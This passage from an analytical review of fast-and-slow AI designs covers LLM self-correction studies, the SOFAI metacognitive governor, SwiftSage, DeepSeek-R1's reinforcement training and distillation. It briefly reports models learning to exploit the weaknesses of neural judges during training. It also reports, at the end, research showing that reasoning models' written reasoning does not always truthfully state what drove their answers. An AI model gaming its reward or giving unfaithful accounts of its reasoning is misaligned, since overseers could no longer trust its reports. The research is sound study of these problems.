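| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% |

The usual argument for self-checking is that verifying an answer is often easier than finding one, as in the Game of 24. Kambhampati and his colleagues reply that this is true of algorithms but irrelevant to a system that retrieves answers. Graph colouring supports them, since GPT-4 accepted right colourings less often than wrong ones, although checking a colouring is simple. But the Game of 24 results support self-checking, because GPT-4 could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well even though it solved only 5% of the hard puzzles.

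In fact, a judge that good should have helped. If a fraction *q* of proposals is right, and the judge accepts right ones with probability *r* and wrong ones with probability *w*, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*)

With *q* = 0.05, *r* = 0.79 and *w* = 0.10, this is about 0.29. That is far better than 5%, but the real loop reached only 3%. The judging test included easier puzzles, so GPT-4 may have been worse at spotting its own errors on the hard ones. Its criticisms also often contained false claims and wrong suggestions, which may have misled its later attempts. A judge's error rates on a separate test therefore don't predict how well it will work in a loop with its own generator.

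### Correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar decline on more ordinary questions. They prompted models to answer, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

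Earlier researchers had reported gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K. The help prevents a model from spoiling an answer that is already right, which is the main danger for a model that is usually right. If *a* is the initial accuracy, a review improves matters only if

(1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers it fixes) > *a* × (share of right answers it spoils)

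At 95.5%, the reviewer has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

The wording of the review prompt also affected the results. In one case, GPT-3.5 had correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. The next prompt told it to "find problems with your answer", and it reported a mistake. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0%, or one question in 200, after a prompt to verify the answer and explain. Llama-2 lost accuracy with every wording. Huang and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that review didn't help these models, but weaker evidence that it did much harm to the best of them. The title of a later paper, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), contradicts theirs.

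Debate between copies of a model did not do better either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### Using probabilities instead of opinions

A controller can also use a model's fast judgments without asking the model to evaluate its own work. Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues proposed this in *ThinkSum* (2022), about seven months before Tree of Thoughts. They describe System 2 as a "controller" of System 1. Their controller breaks a question into many small queries ("Think") and combines the resulting probabilities with a fixed formula ("Sum").

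One task is to find the odd word out among glass, head, arm, leg, hand and foot. For each pair of words, the program reads off the probability *P*ᵢⱼ that the model would continue a list with word *i* after word *j*. It then picks the word with the lowest product

∏ⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ

which should be "glass", because the body parts make one another likely. GPT-3 got 27% of such questions right when it answered directly and 80% with ThinkSum, equal to the human average. Even GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model, reached 71%. The formula cannot be talked out of a right answer, but people had to devise a suitable one for each kind of task, and it didn't always help. On a test called Known Unknowns, GPT-3's score fell from 61% to 54%.

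Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MTMT*, used probabilities to decide when to search. They call GPT-4o mini "System 1" and measure its doubt by the perplexity of its answer, which for tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is

(∏ᵢ 1 / P(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens))^(1/*n*)

One threshold, 1.25, corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.8. When the score is above the threshold, meaning the model is less confident than this, the program generates sub-questions and tries again. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 44.0%, though prompting with three worked examples gave 41.1% with no search. On GSM8K, accuracy barely changed because the model was nearly always confident and the program rarely intervened.

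### Models trained to reason

Kambhampati and colleagues allowed one exception to their scepticism. They thought a model trained on corrections as well as correct answers might learn to criticise usefully. Developers have since trained reasoning models that try alternatives and recheck steps within a single chain of thought, so they can search without an outer program.

GPT-4o, which answers without such training, solved 9% of Game of 24 puzzles with a chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts, according to *MDToC* (2025). *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, June 2025) tested reasoning models without a search program or the use of code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76%, o3 54% and DeepSeek-R1 47%, even though each prompt contained 25 puzzles. Gemini's score roughly matched GPT-4's with Tree of Thoughts. A small model trained only on a close relative of the game, with four numbers and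 a varying target, reached 98.9% in *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026).

Researchers have since moved on to harder puzzles. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none of the logic-grid problems in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82 of 300 with reasoning on. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1% on *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a set of human-written riddles, ciphers and other problems.

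The change in planning is more damaging to Kambhampati's position. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, much harder than those in earlier tests. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the usual test. The models worked without tools or feedback.

| | Ordinary names | Random names |
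|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The right-hand column gives results with random names in place of the original ones, as in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had solved almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with the random names. In four of the domains it often recognised the underlying puzzle anyway, so memory may have helped there. In the other four it solved just seven fewer in total, so it is no longer true that language models can't plan.

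These results don't show whether the improvement came from better checking or better proposing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models still have a "blind spot" in self-correction, and *interwhen* (2026) adds verification to reasoning models while they work. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not solve 115 of the 360 problems, and its plans are not guaranteed to be valid. VAL can determine whether any plan written in its formal language is valid, and a conventional planner can often find a valid plan in seconds on a single processor core, with far less energy than the language model.

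## A governor that chooses between a fast and a slow solver

Anyone with both a language model and a conventional planner needs a way to choose between them. Francesca Rossi of IBM and colleagues at several universities have worked on this since 2020, when they published their list of open questions about fast and slow AI. In their design, SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"), a separate metacognitive module makes the choice.

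### The fast solver goes first

SOFAI has fast solvers, which answer from past experience, and slow solvers, which reason about the problem at hand. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) labels them S1 and S2 after Kahneman's systems. A fast solver is usually a trained model, while a slow one usually follows explicit rules. Every new problem goes to a fast solver, which returns an answer and a confidence level. A slow solver runs only when the metacognitive module calls it.

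The module therefore examines the fast solver's answer and either accepts it or escalates to the slow solver, whereas a commercial router may pick a solver in advance. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) proposes a similar "metacognitive controller" and calls metacognition the main insight that behavioural science can offer AI developers. Rossi's group also keeps the module separate so that engineers can add or remove solvers without changing the others.

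The module decides in up to two phases. It first checks whether the fast answer is good enough, based on the answer itself and the fast solver's confidence and past record. It also accepts the fast answer if there is no time for anything else. If the answer is not good enough and the task requires full correctness, the slow solver runs at once. If a partly correct answer would be acceptable, the module moves to the second phase and compares the slow solver's expected gain with the resources it would use.

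Fabiano and colleagues liken the first phase to the rapid, unconscious assessments people make of their own answers, and the second to conscious introspection. In the program, both are short calculations. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, give the rules for a program that moves around a grid. In the first phase, the module computes

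trust = min(confidence, share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no constraint)

It takes a second look if trust is no higher than a "risk aversion" setting between 0 and 1, or if the path so far has gone worse than usual. In the second phase, the cost of the slow solver is the time it will probably take divided by the time left, and the module calls it if

expected reward of slow move − expected reward of fast move ≥ cost − *r*

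where *r* is a correction based on past mistakes. Suppose the slow solver needs 20 of the remaining 100 milliseconds, so the cost is 0.2, and the expected gain is 0.15 after rescaling. With *r* = 0, the module keeps the fast move. With *r* = 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.1 and the slow solver runs. An earlier version, which Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, divided the gain by the cost instead.

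The module sets the correction *r* between problems, in a mode called reflection. It has the slow solver redo some past paths from the first fast move onwards and compares the results. If the slow solver would have done better, *r* rises and the module escalates more often. In another mode, called learning, the module records which solver made each decision and how that decision turned out, and it can use these records to update the fast solvers.

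Reflection partly addresses the switching problem that De Neys raised about human reasoning. It can reveal the fast solver's confident mistakes because it doesn't require anything to have looked wrong at the time. But it does require a slow solver worth imitating and a way to score both solvers' results.

### Ten grids

The grid has nine rows and nine columns, and the program has to reach a goal whose position it doesn't know. Each move costs 4 points, and each broken constraint, such as entering a penalised cell or moving in a penalised direction, costs 50. Reaching the goal earns 10. A path of five moves that breaks no constraint therefore scores

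5 × (−4) + 10 = −10

One move in ten may go astray at random.

The fast solver looks up which move from the current cell has worked best before. The slow solver uses a model of human choice from psychology, in which attention shifts at random between reaching the goal quickly and avoiding penalties, and preferences build up until one move passes a threshold. Its estimates of each move come from an earlier training phase, so it starts with information about the grid that the fast solver still has to gather.

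These are averages over 500 paths on each of ten grids:

| | Reward | Time (milliseconds) | Path length (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −621.68 | 26.28 | 21.55 |
| Slow solver alone | −208.07 | 235.84 | 11.47 |
| SOFAI | −156.37 | 99.61 | 16.31 |

In the table Fabiano and colleagues report, SOFAI had the best reward, but it took almost four times as long as the fast solver, and its paths were 42% longer than the slow solver's. These results contradict their statement that SOFAI did better than either solver alone "in all the considered criteria". Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, who report the same figures, acknowledge that the fast solver is always quicker.

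The advantage in reward is also uncertain, because paths on the same grid are not independent and ten grids is a small sample. The averages differed by 52 points, with standard deviations of 283 for SOFAI and 437 for the slow solver. With 5,000 paths each, that spread alone would not make the difference uncertain.

In further runs that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report in an appendix, the advantage mostly disappears. They tried 30 versions of SOFAI, varying the fast solver's randomness, one threshold in the first phase, and whether reflection was on. With four penalised directions, as in the main experiment, the slow solver alone averaged −157.71 and no version of SOFAI beat it. With three penalised directions, one version beat the slow solver by less than 2 points. SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in 56 of the 60 comparisons, so the evidence that it saves time is much better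 than the evidence that it makes better decisions.

According to the article, reflection improved performance on every measure. In the appendix, reflection raised the average reward in 23 of 30 comparisons but made the system slower in all 30.

The module adapted to the quality of the fast solver. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, SOFAI's reward in the main experiment was −213.22, close to that of the slow solver alone. Compared with no randomness, making one in four of the fast solver's moves random raised SOFAI's reward to −121.50 and shortened its paths to 9.44 moves, because a fast solver that always repeats its best past move can get stuck in a loop.

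Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1, which makes the system recheck every fast move, increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%. Broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per path. Engineers can therefore make the system more careful when mistakes would be serious, which is one of the triggers Booch and colleagues had suggested.

SOFAI also came to rely less on slow thinking with practice. In the version in the table, the two solvers took turns making most of the moves for about 150 paths, and then the fast solver made most of them. The fast solver could reuse good moves that the slow solver had found, much as a person's slow thinking trains their fast thinking.

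### Planning problems

Fabiano and colleagues also tested SOFAI on 600 planning problems from six domains, including Blocksworld. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model for code fine-tuned on planning problems. The slow solver was a conventional planner, either Fast Downward, which searched for the shortest plan, or LPG, which used local search and often returned a longer one. Each planner had 60 seconds per problem.

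The metacognitive module simulated Plansformer's plan and checked how many goals it met. If the plan met them all, the module accepted it. Otherwise, the module estimated from similar past problems whether the planner had time to finish, and called the planner if so. The second phase never ran, because only fully correct plans counted.

| | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan | Average time (seconds) |
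|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.21 |
| Fast Downward | 76.2% | 76.2% | 17.07 |
| LPG | 100% | 45.5% | 0.66 |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 84.3% | 81.0% | 8.72 |
| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76.2% | 2.44 |

With Fast Downward as the planner, SOFAI solved more problems than either component alone and took about half as long as the planner. In Blocksworld, Plansformer solved 68 of 100 problems, Fast Downward 51, and the combination 83. Because the two programs had different weaknesses, Fast Downward could solve 15 of the 32 problems that Plansformer failed.

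LPG, the "slow" solver, solved every problem in less than a third of the time that Plansformer, the "fast" one, took. Running Plansformer first made the system almost four times slower and solved no additional problems, though it produced many more shortest plans. A designer who cared only about getting a valid plan quickly would have done better to use LPG alone. Fabiano and colleagues call the combination of Plansformer and LPG the most effective, citing its average optimality in particular, but the version with Fast Downward scored higher on that measure.

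### Feedback before escalation

The original SOFAI gives the fast solver one attempt. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, let it try again. Their version, SOFAI-LM, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes an answer without writing out its reasoning first.
2. A program checks the answer and, if it is wrong, lists the errors.
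3. The model tries again with this feedback, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If it still fails, or stops improving, the system calls a reasoning model.

One of their tasks is graph colouring. In one example, a graph has ten points, *a* to *j*, and these twelve connections:

*ab*, *ac*, *bd*, *be*, *cf*, *dg*, *eh*, *fi*, *gj*, *hi*, *hj*, *ij*

The model may use four colours, numbered 1 to 4, and connected points must differ. The checker computes

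*C* = connections whose ends have different colours / all connections

and accepts the answer only if *C* = 1. Khandelwal and colleagues show a first attempt and two possible second attempts, one that fails and one that succeeds:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | *g* | *h* | *i* | *j* | Conflicts | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | *fi*, *hi*, *hj*, *ij* | 8/12 |
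| Second, failing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | *ac* | 11/12 |
| Second, succeeding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | none | 12/12 |

The feedback on the first attempt lists the conflict among *h*, *i* and *j*, which are connected and share colour 3, but omits the one between *f* and *i*. The omission is presumably a slip in the illustration, since the published algorithm collects every conflict. The feedback also includes a solved "related subproblem", the triangle *h*, *i*, *j* with colours 1, 2 and 3, so the checker does a little of the solving too. The second attempt uses exactly those colours for the triangle, but still fails.

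The other task is debugging. Each program has one bug, and the checker sends the model's corrected version to LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, which runs it on hidden tests. If any test fails, the feedback includes the last failing input, the expected output and the actual output. For example, one program should return the *k*th factor of a number. The factors of 4 are 1, 2 and 4, so the third is 4, but the feedback might show that the program returned −1.

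These are the success rates with IBM's Granite 3.3 as the fast model and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters:

| | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Debugging Python | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging C++ | 40% | 73% |

SOFAI-LM also took less time on average. Granite with feedback and no written reasoning also beat Granite with reasoning switched on, so differences between the two models' training don't explain the result.

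But the comparison favours SOFAI-LM. Its language model had up to 15 attempts with an exact checker and could then hand over to the reasoning model. The reasoning model alone had one attempt and no checker. A test of whether a fast model with feedback is better than a slow one would need to give both the same checker and number of attempts. It would also need to include retries without feedback, which Stechly and colleagues had found to work better than detailed criticism in three of four domains.

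Performance also depended on what information the controller passed to each model. The language model did better when the checker put each error on its own line than when it gave the same information in a single line. It also did better with a memory of past problems and their solutions than with one that included failed attempts. The reasoning model did best on graph colouring when it received only the original problem, but it did better on debugging when it also saw earlier attempts. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a nearly correct program needs only a local repair, while a bad colouring may need changes everywhere, so an earlier attempt is a distraction.

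### Dependence on the check

A checker can verify a colouring by looking at each connection once, but verifying a claim that no colouring exists is much harder because it may require searching a huge number of possibilities. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate version of SOFAI that accepted such claims unchecked. It paired a language model with an exact solver and allowed either to declare a graph unsolvable.

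On a mixed set of 50-point graphs, half of them unsolvable, this system scored 27.7%. The original SOFAI scored 2.1%, and the exact solver scored zero within the 200-second limit. But on separate sets of the same size, the system correctly identified 53.9% of the unsolvable graphs and solved none of the solvable ones. A program that always answered "not solvable" would have scored 50% on the mixed set. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that accepting "not solvable" answers without proof can bias the results. They also counted a problem as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

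Retries make an unreliable check more dangerous. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and the fast model cannot solve the problem. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 bad answers gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

More than half of such problems would end with a wrong answer without reaching the slow solver. An exact check would send all of them to the slow solver.

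The debugging tests are somewhere in between. A correct program passes them all, but so can a program with an error that no test covers. The tests are still a much better check than we have for most writing or advice.

For those tasks, Rossi proposes evaluators that compare a model's answers with company policies, ethical standards or rules for the task. She describes this to Brodsky in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article published by IBM, as having "an intelligent judge between input and output". An advantage of keeping the evaluators separate is that a company could use different ones in different countries and update them without retraining the language model. However, the article gives no measurements of how often such evaluators are right. Rossi also says that one or two rounds of feedback are often enough, but on the 25-point graphs, success continued to rise up to 15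 attempts, even with exact feedback.

An evaluator that is itself a language model reintroduces the problems that Stechly and colleagues found when GPT-4 criticised its own answers. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) still describe language models as limited in their ability to monitor, diagnose and correct their own errors.

A track record could also substitute for an exact check, as it did in the grid program. It works there because the grid has only 81 cells, so the module soon has many past results for each. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: the Role of Metacognition* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), an early description of SOFAI, assumes "enough past experience about exactly the same problem". People rarely ask a chatbot exactly the same question in the same circumstances, so its controller would have to decide which earlier questions were similar enough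 to count. A superficial resemblance could mislead it, as in the pairs of trick questions that differ by only a word or two.

### A switch based on trouble

A controller can also wait for something to go wrong before calling the slow solver. In *SwiftSage*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) built an agent for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. To test whether a substance conducts electricity, for instance, the agent has to find a battery and a bulb, build a circuit and interpret the result.

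Swift, a small language model with 770 million parameters, chooses most of the actions. Lin and colleagues trained it to imitate a program that could complete the tasks. Swift does well early in a task, but it tends to repeat useless actions after an unexpected problem, such as a broken stove. Its training examples contained only correct actions, so it had little chance to learn to recover from mistakes.

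Hand-written rules then switch to Sage, which uses a large language model such as GPT-4. One prompt asks the model which objects it needs and which are still missing, what the subgoals are and which it has completed, and whether it has made any mistakes. A second prompt has the model turn the resulting plan into a series of actions. The agent carries out several actions for each use of the large model, whereas competing agents called one at every step.

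SwiftSage averaged 84.7 points out of 100 across 30 types of task. Of three agents that relied on prompting a large model, SayCan scored 33.8, ReAct 36.4 and Reflexion 45.3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching between solvers, because Swift was trained on ScienceWorld and the large models in the other agents were not.

Lin and colleagues call the small model System 1 and GPT-4 System 2, whereas SOFAI-LM's fast solver is a language model that answers directly. Their switch matches Kahneman's account more closely than the labels do, since a broken stove is the kind of surprise that he says activates System 2. The signal is also easy to obtain, because the simulation's output shows when an action fails.

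A switch triggered by signs of trouble happens only after the agent has acted. Lin and colleagues criticise Reflexion for learning from failed attempts that might be irreversible in the real world, and the same objection applies, to a lesser degree, to this kind of switch. The switch may also never be triggered, because an agent that deletes the wrong file may get no error message.

### Talking while planning

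SOFAI makes the user wait whenever it escalates to its slow solver. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind design that avoids most of this delay. A "Talker", compared to System 1, converses with the user. A "Reasoner", compared to System 2, makes plans, calls tools and keeps a structured record of the user's inferred goals, habits and difficulties.

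The Talker and the Reasoner communicate mainly through a shared memory. When the user sends a message, the Talker replies based on the message, the conversation so far and the latest beliefs in memory. The Reasoner processes the same conversation, takes as many steps as it needs, and saves its new beliefs and plans. The Talker normally doesn't wait for it.

Both components work on the conversation here, so no governor chooses between fast and slow answers. The design saves the user time but not necessarily computation. The Reasoner normally doesn't check the Talker's replies before they reach the user. If it later finds a mistake, it can influence only what the Talker writes next.

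Christakopoulou and colleagues applied the design to a sleep coach. Suppose a user who has been following a plan for early nights mentions a new job with night shifts. The Talker can respond sensibly to the news, but it still has the old plan in memory and may keep recommending an early bedtime until the Reasoner updates the plan. Being one turn out of date does little harm in casual conversation, but it matters more if the user has just mentioned a medical condition.

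For such cases, the design includes a setting that makes the Talker wait for the Reasoner, for example when the user asks for a complex coaching plan. Christakopoulou and colleagues compare this to System 2 overruling System 1. Something still has to determine when to wait, and a request for a plan is easier to recognise than a passing remark that makes the current plan wrong. They evaluated the coach qualitatively, so their results don't show how often the Talker gives outdated advice or how much of it waiting would prevent.

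## Reasoning models that deliberate in their own text

In the designs described so far, the control layer is a separate, hand-written program, such as a rule-based checker, a search procedure or a governor with thresholds. Reasoning models handle much of this control in the text they generate.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

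Researchers soon applied Kahneman's labels to reasoning models. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of the field, describes o1, its successor o3 and R1 as "closely mimicking the deliberate reasoning of System 2". That is a fair description of what these models write, but their training method came from reinforcement learning, not psychology.

### Learning from sixteen attempts

DeepSeek started with a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually go on to train such a model to imitate solutions written by people. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this stage, because human solutions often leave out the checking and might limit what the model could discover. Training instead repeated these steps:

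1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same question.
2. A program scores each one. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known answer, and for coding it runs tests. A solution also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network to make the text of above-average solutions more probable and the text of below-average ones less probable.

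If *r*ᵢ is the score of solution *i*, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and that solutions are scored only on correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Like Nye and colleagues' checker, this method can't help unless the generator sometimes produces a right answer.

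The score covers only the whole solution, whereas GPT-4 rated individual steps in Tree of Thoughts. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well a partial solution will turn out. That network is in effect a monitor, and DeepSeek's algorithm replaces it with the group's average score.

DeepSeek updated R1-Zero 10,400 times, using 32 questions per update and about 5.3 million attempts in total. It scored the attempts with fixed rules because it had found that a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a neural network that judges its answers. Fixed rules restrict the method to questions with checkable answers. The released R1 also had to handle ordinary conversation, so DeepSeek used neural judges for that, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another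 survey, attributes this order to how fragile the reasoning skills are early in training.

DeepSeek's verifier checks answers much as VAL checks plans in Kambhampati's planning loop, but only during training. VAL can reject a bad plan before anybody acts on it. Training with the verifier made wrong answers less likely, but when someone uses R1, nothing outside the model checks the answer unless a developer adds a checker.

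### "Wait"

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. These were very strong results in January 2025, though later models have surpassed them.

The solutions also became much longer, although the scoring didn't reward length. Both accuracy and length jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The old limit had probably been cutting off useful work.

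As training went on, the model checked its results and explored alternatives more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek's best-known example is a question about the equation

√(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*

The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again.

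The example is less impressive than it sounds. The equation that the model abandoned was correct, and it factors into

(*x*² − *x* − *a*)(*x*² + *x* + 1 − *a*) = 0

which leads to the answer. After the "aha moment", the published extract simply repeats the first squaring. The AIME scores show that the training worked, but a model can announce an insight without having found anything.

DeepSeek emphasises that it did not explicitly teach R1-Zero how to reason. But the base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek suggests that this data enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

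R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, and later rewarded the model for keeping to one language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. R1's reasoning thus resembles a person thinking aloud partly because DeepSeek wanted it to be readable.

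### What the training added

If a base model can already sometimes produce a good solution, reinforcement learning might teach it new ways of reasoning or only when to use the ones it has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by making base models reason without retraining them.

Their method relies on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Adding a suitable set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations pushes a model towards a particular behaviour. The researchers sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories according to their activations. The categories correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, the researchers trained a vector that pushes the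 base model to take that kind of step.

Finally, they ran the two models side by side. When both predicted the same next token, the program kept it. When they disagreed, the program found the category that was most active in the reasoning model, added the matching vector to the base model's activations, and let the base model write the token. The result is a hybrid, whose success they measured as

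gap recovered = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reasoning model | Base model's accuracy | Hybrid's accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
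| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Like R1-Zero, the ORZ (Open-Reasoner-Zero) models learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by training smaller models to imitate R1's written reasoning. QwQ-32B received both kinds of training. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the four ORZ models and about 11% for the other five.

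With the ORZ models, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Control experiments on two of them show that the choice of step mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while a version that picked categories at random recovered only 20% to 28%. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new kinds. If so, reinforcement learning produces a learned controller. SOFAI's engineers set the thresholds for calling the slow solver, whereas an ORZ model learns when to recheck from millions of scored attempts. Because this controller is spread through the network that does the reasoning, it has no setting like SOFAI's "risk aversion" that people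 can adjust. It also fits Kahneman's scheme poorly, because he assigns monitoring to System 2, but a trained tendency to write "wait" at the right moment resembles the practised skills he places in System 1.

The evidence is strongest for the smallest models, where reinforcement learning had produced the smallest gains. It had raised ORZ-0.5B's accuracy on MATH500 by only 9 points. For the two larger ORZ models, the hybrids recovered between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two harder sets of problems, so those models may have learned more than timing.

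The hybrid also runs the whole reasoning model alongside the base model, rather than just a small controller, to show where the base model is about to diverge and what kind of step to take instead. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results for models trained by imitation could mean that the vectors failed to capture what those models do.

### From slow answers to fast ones

Developers can also train a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines System 1 as a model's direct answer and System 2 as any method that generates intermediate tokens first. Yu and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop called "System-2 Reasoning at Scale", which suggests the label had become common.

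The researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat answer each question more than once by a slow method. When its answers were consistent, they kept the question and answer, threw away the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give that answer directly. They didn't tell it which answers were right.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
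| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The figures for judging replies are rates of agreement with human experts. On this task, the slow method generated about 2,060 tokens per judgment, compared with 4 for the trained model.

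In the last-letter task, the correct answer for "Edgar Bob" is "rb". The trained model did far better than the method it learned from, partly because the researchers had discarded inconsistent answers. But training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised its score to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement came without any slow thinking.

The training failed completely on GSM8K, probably in part because only 57% of the answers the model trained on were right. More fundamentally, these questions need several intermediate results, and a direct answer leaves little room to write them down.

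Yu and colleagues compare the process to how a driver puts effort into planning a new route to work and later drives it without thinking. They also point out that people can't do some tasks without deliberate reasoning, however much they practise.

The comparison leaves out feedback. A driver who takes a wrong turn eventually notices, but this model's answers were checked only for consistency with one another. If the model made the same error every time, the error would pass the filter and training would make it automatic.

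### Hints that go unmentioned

A model that answers directly also leaves no reasoning to inspect. How much that matters depends on what the reasoning would have revealed. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model.

The scores of reasoning models are good evidence that writing out their reasoning helps them compute answers, but not that the text accurately describes what caused an answer. Similarly, a person may solve a problem better by talking it through and still give a false account of how they solved it.

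Researchers at Anthropic tested whether the reports are truthful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and applies a similar test to 12 models with publicly available weights. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
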